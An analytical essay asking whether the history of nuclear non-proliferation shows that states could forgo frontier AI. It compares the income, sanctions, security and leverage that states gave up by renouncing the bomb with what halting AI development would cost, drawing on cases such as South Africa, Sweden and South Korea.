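# Why forgoing nuclear weapons was cheaper than forgoing frontier AI

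## What is being compared when nuclear restraint is set beside AI restraint?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Nearly all the others have promised by treaty to go without them, although no world government enforces that promise. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this record as a sign that states could restrain dangerous AI in the same way. Others object that states would give up more by forgoing AI. Nuclear weapons earn nothing, so most states lost little income by going without them, whereas the most capable AI systems are expected to bring large commercial and military gains.

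One argument that states cannot restrain themselves goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that people with no common power over them cannot rely on each other's promises. Each has reason to arm in case the others do, so all arm and end up worse off. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the peace. By the same reasoning, an agreement to forgo a technology that endangers everyone but benefits its owner will break down unless a central power enforces it. States have no such power above them, so Sætra (2022) argues for a world government in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*.

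The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part I* uses imaginary x-ray glasses to illustrate the problem. Everyone might prefer a world without them, but each person gains from owning a pair, so an agreement never to use them is unstable and soon everyone has a pair. Its sequel, *AI and Leviathan Part II*, traces Hobbes's case for a central power to what economists call a negative externality, a harm that one person's action does to others. On this view, the case grows stronger as technology lets individuals do more.

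Nuclear weapons look like a counterexample to Hobbes's argument that restraint requires a common authority. In 1946 the United States proposed something close to his remedy, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports one explanation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Restraint came later and by other means. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points to the stigma that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty helped attach to nuclear weapons, and to reciprocity, in which each superpower accepted limits because the other did.

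A Hobbesian could still defend their view here. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Two states that could pressure the others backed the agreement, which gave it much weaker enforcement than a world government would provide, but stronger enforcement than a promise among equals.

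### The treaty and the frontier

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep theirs for the time being, but commit to negotiating towards disarmament. All parties may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those without weapons accept inspections, known as safeguards, of their civilian nuclear material.

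The Non-Proliferation Treaty had 191 member states in May 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four and the five states the treaty permits to have nuclear weapons are the nine that have them. The treaty's other members, about 185 states, have renounced them.

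The bargain has worked better at limiting the number of nuclear-armed states than at disarming them. Few states have acquired the bomb since the treaty took effect in 1970, but those that already had it have kept it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, some 130 more than a year before. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

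Renunciation is under strain too. In May 2026 a conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed text, as the previous two had. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) adds that Iran was still a member at that point and officially maintained that it did not seek the bomb.

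In this comparison, frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A general system can write software, analyse documents and answer scientific questions without a separate design for each task. Because the definition is relative, a system that counted as frontier AI two years ago may be ordinary today, and a state could forgo the next generation while still using the present one. Much of the argument concerns what later generations might bring, especially superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds humans at almost every mental task.

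In late 2026 private companies do most frontier AI development, using compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which AI systems are trained and run, whereas governments have controlled nuclear weapons from the start. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observes that company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic individually decide to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She also cites two experts who find no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

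### Who makes the comparison

Gibbons calls the likeness between AI and nuclear weapons "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. People draw opposite conclusions from it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to acquire advanced AI before anyone else. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Advocates of restraint cite the later NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an AI body modelled on the IAEA.

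Scholars have been at it for some years as well. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history to derive lessons for governing AI, and selected 43 items. They fall into four groups:

- the early years of nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it
- strategy between rival powers
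- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety rules.

Some proposals for AI restraint would control advanced chips much as states control fissile material. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power refrains from seeking dominance because rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure.

The figure of 43 does not measure how many authors accept the analogy. Hatz left out works that discuss it without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, which probably excluded many short dismissals. Several of the authors she did include use nuclear history to warn about what will fail.

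Of the criticisms in Hatz's review, the one most relevant to how much states give up by holding back is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals discussable. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not answer the objection about what states give up, which concerns using that history as evidence that they would hold back.

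### The objection

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. States renounced nuclear weapons because renunciation was cheap.
2. Forgoing frontier AI is expensive.
3. So the nuclear record is weak evidence that states would forgo frontier AI.

Premise 1 concerns how much states gave up by forgoing the bomb and why they did it. Testing the first part means asking whether they lost income, how much security they lost, and how they kept nuclear power without the weapon. The evidence on security also bears on their motive, since a state may renounce the bomb because of an ally's protection or pressure, however much it gives up. Premise 2 depends on what forgoing frontier AI would sacrifice, who would bear the loss, and whether anyone can separate the dangerous part of AI from the valuable part.

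The conclusion that nuclear restraint is a poor guide to AI restraint depends on an assumption that usually goes unstated, that making a small sacrifice is little evidence of willingness to make a large one. Cases in which states or firms gave up technology that would have benefited them test this assumption. Even if the conclusion holds, the larger sacrifice might rule out an agreement, or it might only require stronger enforcement, perhaps by the central authority that Hobbes had in mind.

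"Cheap" and "expensive" need a common measure. The cost of restraint is the value of what a state or firm loses by forgoing a technology, minus the value of what it is spared:

*cost of restraint = (income + security + prestige lost) − (spending + penalties + danger avoided)*

The security a state loses by forgoing nuclear weapons is mainly the power to deter an attacker. In return, it avoids the expense of the programme, possible sanctions, and dangers such as accidents or a neighbour arming in reply. A state that forgoes frontier AI loses income, including sales and the growth that better systems might bring, and avoids dangers that include misuse and loss of human control. Restraint leaves a state better off when what it avoids outweighs what it gives up. There is no agreed way to measure deterrence, prestige and money in the same unit, so this comparison is more a way to organise an argument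 than a calculation. Explaining a decision also requires knowing how the government of the day judged these gains and losses, and its judgement may have been badly wrong.

Dasdan (2025) states the objection most directly in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Nuclear weapons have high strategic value, he writes, but "their value is purely military. Economic incentives for nuclear development are weak." AI, by contrast, has extreme military and economic value, so commercial competition would still drive development if governments restrained military competition, and military rivalry would still drive it if firms agreed to slow down. Dasdan allows one exception on the nuclear side, civilian power, but sets it aside because it proved separable from weapons. He thinks civilian and military AI cannot be separated in this way.

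Dasdan's preliminary working paper, which he says he wrote with the help of three AI systems, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest case on every one. This is weak support for the contrast between nuclear and AI restraint, because the ratings are verbal grades such as "high" and "extreme", with no estimate of income lost. Two of the eight dimensions, strategic value and the convergence of economic and military aims, also largely count the same fact twice.

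The paper's numerical "Tragedy Index" also deserves caution. It gives AI a score of about 3,981, or about 1,000 if those involved discount the risk of catastrophe. Dasdan calls the lower score comparable to climate change and bank runs. The higher score is only about four times as large, yet in his abstract he describes the difficulty as "orders-of-magnitude" greater than in such cases. The contrast in premise 2 is plausible without the index, but it needs better evidence.

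Dasdan's framework is more useful for distinguishing a state that stops alone from one that stops along with everyone else, a difference the word "expensive" obscures. He argues that each actor does best by pressing ahead whatever the others do, yet all would do better if all held back. In the sum above, the cost of restraint is therefore positive for a state that stops alone and negative if everyone stops. The security term accounts for part of the difference, since a state that stops alone falls behind its rivals. The danger term also contributes, because a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI would strike everyone, whoever built the system, so a state that stops alone gives up the gains and escapes little of the risk.

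The claim that everyone would gain from stopping together depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on whether governments and firms take that risk seriously. Dasdan admits that the second condition is more doubtful. A government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may expect to lose more than it gains from a halt, even if everyone stops.

Most states that renounced nuclear weapons did so while others kept theirs. If premise 1 is right, these states lost almost nothing or even gained by renouncing them, so they had no need to wait for others to do the same.

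### Forms of restraint

A state can forgo nuclear weapons by never starting a program, which means giving up a possibility. Dismantling existing weapons is very different, because the state has already paid for them and has to overrule the people who built them.

| Form of restraint | Nuclear example | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Never building | Most parties to the NPT | A country with no frontier developer chooses not to create one |
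| Stopping a programme | Sweden, which abandoned its weapons research | A firm halts work on its next model |
| Limiting an arsenal | The United States and Russia under New START | Governments cap the compute that any one system may use |
| Giving up an arsenal | South Africa, which dismantled the weapons it had built | A firm withdraws and deletes a model already in use |

The nuclear record has many cases in the first row and few in the last. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so a proposal to stop at today's frontier would require little more of them than never building frontier systems. The United States and China, which McNamara describes as the front-runners in AI, would have to halt work in progress or limit what they already have. Their nearest nuclear counterparts are therefore the states with programmes or arsenals, whose restraint has been hardest to obtain.

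## Did going without nuclear weapons cost states any income?

The objection's first premise, that renouncing nuclear weapons was cheap, is easiest to test in money. States that renounced them avoided spending and sanctions but gave up whatever a programme might have earned. Supporters of nuclear programmes have claimed several kinds of return: civil engineering with nuclear explosives, inventions useful elsewhere, cheaper defence, and concessions from other states.

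### The price of an arsenal

The most thorough accounts concern the United States. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) estimates that the country spent nearly $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996. The figure comes from *Atomic Audit*, a four-year study Schwartz directed at the Brookings Institution. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* gives a total of $5.821 trillion once the expected cost of dismantling weapons and dealing with their waste is included. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the study in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nuclear programmes made up roughly 29 per cent of all American military spending in the period.

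Little of this money went on the bombs themselves. Tyler (1999), in *Atomic Accountant*, reports $409 billion for making warheads, against $3.2 trillion for the aircraft, missiles, submarines and other systems to deliver them. The total therefore depends on how much of the armed forces one counts as nuclear. Schwartz attributes 15 per cent of the cost of general-purpose forces to nuclear weapons, or $1.2 trillion, and calls this the largest unknown in the study. At 20 per cent, the total would rise by $400 billion. Schwartz, who once lobbied against nuclear weapons for Greenpeace, regards his total as a minimum, but a sceptic could reply that the Army would have needed many of the soldiers and vehicles in those forces anyway.

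Spending is rising again. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that current American plans would cost $946 billion over ten years, a quarter more than it projected two years earlier. The estimate is in nominal dollars, so inflation accounts for some of the rise. But it leaves out an 81 per cent cost overrun on the new Sentinel missile, as Landay reported for Reuters.

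The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) puts global spending on nuclear weapons at $119 billion in 2025, up 19 per cent in a year, in its latest yearly estimate (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States accounted for about 58 per cent of that, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). North Korea spent the least of the countries listed in ABC Color's *La inversión global en armas nucleares se disparó un 19 %* (2026), at $656 million.

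South Africa built its weapons with much less. *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (Albright 1994, available from the Institute for Science and International Security) describes a programme that completed six weapons and made parts for a seventh. It employed about 100 people in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989, when the government cancelled it. By then it cost 20 to 25 million rand a year to run, or $5.9 to $7.4 million at the 1994 exchange rate. These sums appear to cover Armscor, the state arms company that built the weapons, but not the uranium enrichment plant, even though enrichment was the harder part of the job. Albright still judges that the whole programme cost a tiny fraction of the defence budget.

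| Arsenal | Period | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1940–1996 | about $5.5 trillion | 1996 dollars, including delivery systems and defences |
| United States | 2025–2034 | $946 billion | Planned spending, nominal dollars |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 2025 | $119 billion | ICAN's estimate |
| North Korea | 2025 | $656 million | ICAN's estimate |
| South Africa | Late 1980s | $5.9–7.4 million a year | Running costs, probably without enrichment |

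South Africa is a better guide than the United States to what a handful of bombs would have cost an industrial country. A state with similar skills could have built a small arsenal for very little money, so the saving from not building one probably explains only a small part of why such states held back. The saving might have grown, since arsenals tend to expand. In 1985 President P. W. Botha capped South Africa's programme at seven simple weapons, partly because he saw that the cost could rise steeply.

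ABC Color reports that private companies received at least $38 billion in nuclear weapons contracts, with the American firm Honeywell receiving the most, $5.27 billion. But the customer is the state that owns the arsenal, so the payments move money from taxpayers to contractors and bring in nothing from abroad. They give firms and regions a reason to defend a programme once it exists, and the armed services have a similar reason. Schwartz describes how the US Army of the 1950s, watching the Air Force take a growing share of the military budget, proposed its own range of nuclear weapons and only later worked out how it might use them.

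### Sanctions

Even a cheap bomb can become expensive if other governments penalize the country building it. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, although the reactor had been under international safeguards since 1965, and kept the money South Africa had already paid. According to Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, the national electricity company had also hired the US Department of Energy to enrich uranium for its new power station. A 1978 American law then prevented the company from shipping the uranium to France to be made into fuel, but the department still demanded payment for the enrichment. The two sides settled in 1984 at a substantial loss to the company, though Stumpf does not say how much.

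It is hard to say how much of South Africa's isolation the bomb caused, because most of it was a response to apartheid. Stumpf says that his government saw no point in joining the NPT while its racial policies kept it an outcast anyway. Once F. W. de Klerk began to dismantle apartheid in 1989 and the fighting in Angola wound down, the weapons stood in the way of South Africa's return to the world economy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, notes that the government came to expect more benefit from giving them up than from keeping them.

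Iran, which has no bomb, has paid far more. In *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (2013), a Carnegie Endowment study, Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour put the oil revenue and foreign investment lost to the nuclear programme at well over $100 billion. In 2015 Jack Lew, then US treasury secretary, said that Iran's economy was 15 to 20 per cent smaller than it would have been had it kept growing as it did before 2012, when the toughest oil and banking sanctions took hold. Both figures rest on a guess about how Iran would otherwise have fared. Lew was also defending his government's policy, and Iran's economy suffered from mismanagement and from sanctions imposed for other reasons. But both estimates predate the sanctions that the United States restored in 2018 and the United Nations in 2025.

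Penalties on this scale are not automatic. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests but lifted most of the sanctions within about three years. In 2008 it opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which remains outside the NPT. Israel has not faced penalties comparable to Iran's. A government considering nuclear weapons therefore had to guess how much the major powers would want its cooperation afterwards.

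### Digging canals with bombs

For about twenty years it seemed possible that nuclear explosives would have a commercial use. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare, which aimed to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to free natural gas from tight rock. The project carried out 27 tests. The best known, Sedan, blasted a crater almost 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert in 1962 and scattered radioactive fallout well beyond it.

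Fallout was a major reason the excavation plans ended. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which was an obstacle to blasting a new canal through Central America. Underground explosions to release gas avoided that problem, but three experiments in New Mexico and Colorado between 1967 and 1973 increased the flow of gas by less than hoped, and the gas contained radioactive material that made it unattractive to sell. Local opposition also grew. The United States closed the programme in 1977 without having produced any commercial projects.

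The Soviet Union continued for longer, carrying out about 120 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. Its engineers used them to map deep rock layers, hollow out underground storage and seal gas wells burning out of control. Some of these uses worked, especially sealing wells, but they never became an industry, and several of the explosions contaminated their surroundings.

Nobody could be sure of this outcome when states negotiated the NPT. Non-nuclear states feared that signing would deprive them of a valuable technology, so Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as canal digging, without owning the explosives. Nuclear-armed states would make these benefits available without discrimination, charge as little as possible for the devices, and exclude research and development costs from the price. No country has used the article. In 2000 the parties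 agreed to interpret it in light of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, but has not yet entered into force.

Peaceful nuclear explosives caused a different kind of trouble, because they are physically bombs. South Africa's weapons programme began as a peaceful explosives project. Albright reports that the country's Atomic Energy Board set up a committee in 1969 to study the economics of using nuclear explosives in mining, and the head of government approved development in 1974. India tested what it called a peaceful device that same year, and Stumpf recalls that the hostile reaction showed how far opinion had turned against the idea of peaceful explosives. South African officials disagree about when their project became military, with De Klerk giving the date as 1974 and Stumpf as 1977.

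Article V matters to the comparison with AI because it shows that governments saw a nuclear technology as a source of future income. Brazil stayed out of the NPT until 1998, partly because the treaty barred it from having peaceful nuclear explosives of its own. This supports the objection that states are slower to give up what they expect to profit from. The explosives turned out to have almost no commercial value, and renouncing them cost less than many diplomats had feared in 1968.

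### Spin-offs and cheaper armies

Weapons research also produced knowledge with other uses. The American weapons laboratories were early and demanding buyers of powerful computers, and military work on enrichment and reactors helped start the civilian nuclear industry. In South Africa, the plant that enriched uranium for bombs also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for the country's power station, and it served as a trial run for a larger, semi-commercial enrichment plant.

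South Africa's attempts to earn money from its existing nuclear facilities were disappointing. Stumpf reports that the larger enrichment plant reached full production in 1988 and closed in 1995 because it was expensive to run and the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. The former weapons buildings were converted to commercial work, but on a smaller scale than their managers had wanted. In the United States, some of the money produced nothing, including more than $7 billion that Schwartz says was spent on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never came near a workable design.

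Countries also did not need the bomb to obtain such benefits. West Germany and Japan became leading exporters of machinery and electronics without nuclear weapons, and a government that wants better computers can pay for them directly. A spin-off counts as income lost through restraint only if a weapons programme alone could have produced it, and there are few convincing examples.

Supporters had a stronger argument, which was that nuclear weapons make defence cheaper. When Dwight Eisenhower became US president in 1953, he wanted to contain the Soviet Union without ruining the budget. His "New Look" policy relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation instead of large conventional forces, under the slogan "a bigger bang for a buck". According to Schwartz, the US stockpile grew from about 1,400 bombs in 1953 to more than 24,000 in 1961, most of them for use on the battlefield.

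The Army found that its share of these weapons did not save money. Early models were complicated and needed large crews. War games showed that fighting an enemy who also had them would cost more than conventional war, since a single explosion could kill or injure thousands of soldiers. The Army would need large reserves to replace casualties and a bigger medical corps to treat the wounded. Schwartz complains that officials accepted the slogan even though evidence against it was available at the time.

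His evidence is mainly evidence against battlefield weapons. It does not settle whether threatening to destroy Soviet cities was a cheaper way to deter an invasion of Western Europe than matching the Soviet army division for division. *Atomic Audit* adds up what the United States spent, but there is no record of what the alternative would have cost. American military spending fell after 1953, but the Korean War ended that year, so the fall is poor evidence for either side.

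The bomb may have saved a few states money, since without it they would have had to pay for larger conventional forces or accept more danger. South Africa may have been one of them. Arms embargoes had made it difficult for the government to buy conventional weapons, and Stumpf thinks this probably helped persuade it that it needed a nuclear deterrent. Most countries faced no enemy as strong as the Soviet Union and could buy conventional arms freely, so the bomb would have saved them little on conventional forces.

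### Leverage

A nuclear-armed state might also hope to extract concessions, such as territory, aid, or a better deal in a dispute. South Africa planned to use its bombs somewhat like this, to put pressure on Western governments that might protect it. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States and other Western governments about the bombs. If they still did not help, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground. The plan, which Albright describes as a political bluff intended to blackmail the West, never went beyond the first stage.

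Some South African officials nevertheless believed it had worked. In 1987 technicians put up a shed over an old test shaft in the Kalahari Desert to check whether the shaft was still usable. These officials thought foreign intelligence services spotted the shed, and that Western governments then pressed the Soviet Union and Cuba to leave Angola. Albright reports the belief without endorsing it. The Cuban withdrawal had several other causes, including the easing of the Cold War.

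The broader evidence is mixed. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 intended to force another state to change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from others. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best when the threatening state could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with few bad consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are useless for taking and holding territory, and using one to win a minor dispute would bring enormous condemnation and risk. Nuclear weapons may still deter attack, which Sechser and Fuhrmann treat as a separate matter.

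Other political scientists find that nuclear weapons give states more leverage. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) concludes that when both sides have nuclear weapons, the one with the larger arsenal tends to win. The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A crisis can end well for a state that only wanted to be left alone, which would be a success for deterrence, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Also, if weaker states give way before anyone makes a threat, the data omit the most effective uses of nuclear leverage, a problem that statistics can reduce but not remove.

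Kroenig's result, if correct, is mainly an argument for nuclear powers to build more weapons, and has little bearing on whether a country should build its first. Beardsley and Asal's finding is the relevant one for that decision. But winning a crisis seldom earns a country money, and in the clearest case of payment, the country was paid to stop its weapons work. In 1994 the United States agreed to supply North Korea with fuel oil and arrange the construction of two power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme.

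### Why trading states stayed away from the bomb

The account so far suggests that a first bomb earned little, could be cheap to build, and might bring ruinous sanctions. Governments with more to lose worried more about sanctions. The political scientist Etel Solingen starts from this difference in *Nuclear Logics* and traces nuclear choices to how leaders stay in power at home.

Some leaders rely on economic growth through the world market to stay in power. They need export customers, foreign investment and imported technology, and a nuclear weapons programme endangers all of these. It may provoke sanctions, frighten investors, alarm neighbouring states and divert money from development. The leaders' supporters in business and finance would be among the first to suffer. Such leaders therefore have good reason to forgo nuclear weapons even when they feel insecure.

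Other leaders rule through self-sufficiency, state-owned and military industry, and nationalism. They have less trade to lose, so sanctions hurt them less. A nuclear programme may even help them against domestic rivals by giving them a symbol of national defiance. On this theory, two countries facing the same military threat can give up different amounts by forgoing nuclear weapons, depending on who governs them and how.

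Solingen tests the idea on nine states since the late 1960s. In East Asia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan pursued export-led growth and went without nuclear weapons, while isolated North Korea built them. The pattern was reversed in the Middle East, where Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya came under suspicion of seeking nuclear weapons and Egypt was the exception.

The United States protected Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and pressed them not to build nuclear weapons. One objection is therefore that they held back because they already had the security they needed, and that trade had little to do with it. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book, Solingen accepts that American protection and pressure mattered. She concedes that Japan had so many reasons to abstain, including public revulsion at nuclear weapons, that its decision can't be credited to any one of them, and that American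 coercion was stronger in South Korea.

She answers that protection alone cannot explain the choice. Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea sought the bomb despite alliances with a superpower, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil abandoned their weapons programs without a superpower's guarantee. She adds that the three East Asian allies are the easiest cases for the alliance explanation, so its success there proves little about other countries.

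Solingen notes that Japan made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s and declined to build a bomb, even though confidence in its alliance with the United States was at its lowest and President Nixon's officials signalled that they might tolerate a Japanese bomb. Taiwan faced a constant threat of invasion from China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, yet it gave in to American demands that other governments had resisted. She argues that this was because its ruling party depended on exports, foreign capital and stability at home, all of which a bomb would have put at risk. In South Korea, President Park Chung-hee likewise sought political stability through growth. She argues that this economic strategy also led the three governments to prefer an alliance to self-reliance, so the alliance was partly a result of the economic choice.

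The theory explains these three countries better than it works as a general rule. Britain and France were trading nations when they built their bombs, although that was before the NPT existed and before a programme carried the penalties it does now. India is a harder case, since it tested in 1998, seven years after it began to open its economy, and kept growing. Solingen claims only a tendency, which she says could fail if outward-looking leaders misjudged a nationalist gesture, lost power to protectionists, or fell victim to a global recession. She also admits that nobody has collected systematic evidence of how most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of joining the NPT. Her cases show that economic openness could make the bomb unattractive, but not how many of the treaty's members held back for this reason.

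If she is right even about Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, then some of the countries best able to build a bomb protected their existing income by going without one. In that case, premise 1 understates the point, because the economic part of the cost of restraint was negative for them.

The same ambitions for exports, foreign investment and new technology give a government reason to build frontier AI, since it expects AI to bring them. Taiwan and South Korea, which went without nuclear weapons partly to protect their export industries, now make many of the processors and memory chips that frontier AI systems run on. The business leaders and finance ministries that Solingen counts among the natural opponents of a nuclear programme would probably oppose a halt to AI.

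Trade could still encourage restraint if enough large economies closed their markets to any country that broke an agreement on AI. East Asian leaders feared pursuing the bomb largely because other countries would have penalised them for it. But nuclear programmes already lost money, so sanctions only had to add to the loss. Sanctions over AI would have to cost a country more than it expected to earn by going ahead, and the countries imposing them would lose some trade too.

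## What did renunciation cost in security, and which states paid it?

States that renounced nuclear weapons gave up security as well as money. How much security they lost depended on who threatened them and who would defend them.

Most states never tried to build a bomb. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how the United States treats countries with the means to make one, counts 31 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways of producing material for a weapon. By its count, 13 states have ever had nuclear weapons. Ten built their own, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited theirs when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. That leaves 21 states that could make the material but never had a weapon. For well over a hundred others, joining the NPT meant renouncing something they had no prospect of building soon.

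Some of the 21, such as Canada, which had taken part in the Manhattan Project, never started a weapons programme. Others started one and stopped, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina. South Africa is the only state to have dismantled bombs it built itself.

How much restraint this shows depends on how many states would otherwise have built the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might have it within a decade. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that in the same year the US Defense Department expected only eight more, for a total of twelve. It thought that cost, lack of military need, other countries' reactions and other factors might deter the rest. Nine states have the bomb today, which is far below Kennedy's figure but not much below the department's.

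### Stopping without a formal ally

Sweden was within easy reach of Soviet forces across the Baltic and belonged to no alliance. Its defence research institute began studying the bomb in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander of its armed forces publicly called for one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so they put off the decision and allowed research that would keep the option open. By the 1960s many officers had also become less keen on a bomb, because it would have competed with aircraft and ships for money. The United States opposed a Swedish weapon and sold Sweden reactor technology and enriched uranium on condition that it use them peacefully. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended the last of its weapons research in the early 1970s.

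Sweden received no public promise of protection in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. But Swedish planners expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked, and quietly prepared for it, so Sweden had some of the benefits of an alliance without joining one. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, this no longer seemed enough, and Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

Argentina and Brazil were each other's main rival. Both developed uranium enrichment in secret under military rule, although historians disagree about whether either government, especially Argentina's, had decided to build a bomb. Supplier countries restricted nuclear exports to both. In the 1980s their civilian presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspection agency. Each country's restraint removed the other's best reason for wanting a weapon, so stopping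 together probably made both safer. Argentina had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, but Britain wanted to retake the Falkland Islands, not to conquer Argentina itself.

South Africa gave up much less security when De Klerk ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1989 than it would have five years earlier, because most of the danger the programme was meant to deter had gone. The country had felt more threatened while Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in Angola, but an agreement in December 1988 provided for them to leave, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. Many observers suspect that De Klerk's government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a successor led by the African National Congress.

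### What an ally's protection is worth

Forgoing nuclear weapons is less dangerous for a state under a nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend it. An attacker still has to reckon with the ally's weapons. The promise is never quite certain, because keeping it could lead to the destruction of the ally's own cities. War on the Rocks' *German Atomwaffen and the Superweapon Trap* raises this doubt about a French umbrella over Germany, since leaders in Paris might not risk their own capital for Berlin. Protected states therefore watch how many soldiers the ally keeps on their soil. An American president, for example, would find it hard to ignore an attack that killed thousands of American troops.

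The promise of protection also gives the ally leverage over the state it protects. Building a bomb takes years, and if the ally leaves when it discovers the programme, the state has neither a protector nor a weapon until the bomb is ready. Its enemy then has a reason to strike before that happens. The ally can therefore discourage a weapons programme by threatening to leave as well as by promising to stay. But the threat only works if the state values the protection and believes the ally would leave.

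In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy uses the history of West Germany between 1954 and 1969 to argue that security guarantees may not be enough without a threat to withdraw them. West Germany faced the Soviet army across a land border and had American troops to defend it, yet it remained interested in the bomb. Kennedy once threatened to pull American forces out of Europe unless West Germany scaled back its security cooperation with France. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted this outcome as much as the United States did. In a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti says Soviet concern about West Germany was a large part of why the superpowers cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons.

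South Korea shows both effects in sequence. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there, soon after American responses to North Korean provocations that President Park Chung-hee considered timid. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr 2017) cites the historian Se Young Jang's view that the troop cut was a major catalyst for Park's secret bomb project. Park reportedly told Korean journalists that he had ordered his scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and his government negotiated with France to buy a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts that in June 1975, weeks after South Vietnam fell, Park told the Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

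American officials lobbied the suppliers as well as Park. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify the NPT first, and South Korea did so in April 1975. A French official told the Americans that reprocessing plants made little money, and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled the purchase and compensated the manufacturer. South Korea resisted for some months. In September its acting foreign minister insisted that the plant was for research and complained that Japan was doing the same thing. In October an American official told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. According to Burr, the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

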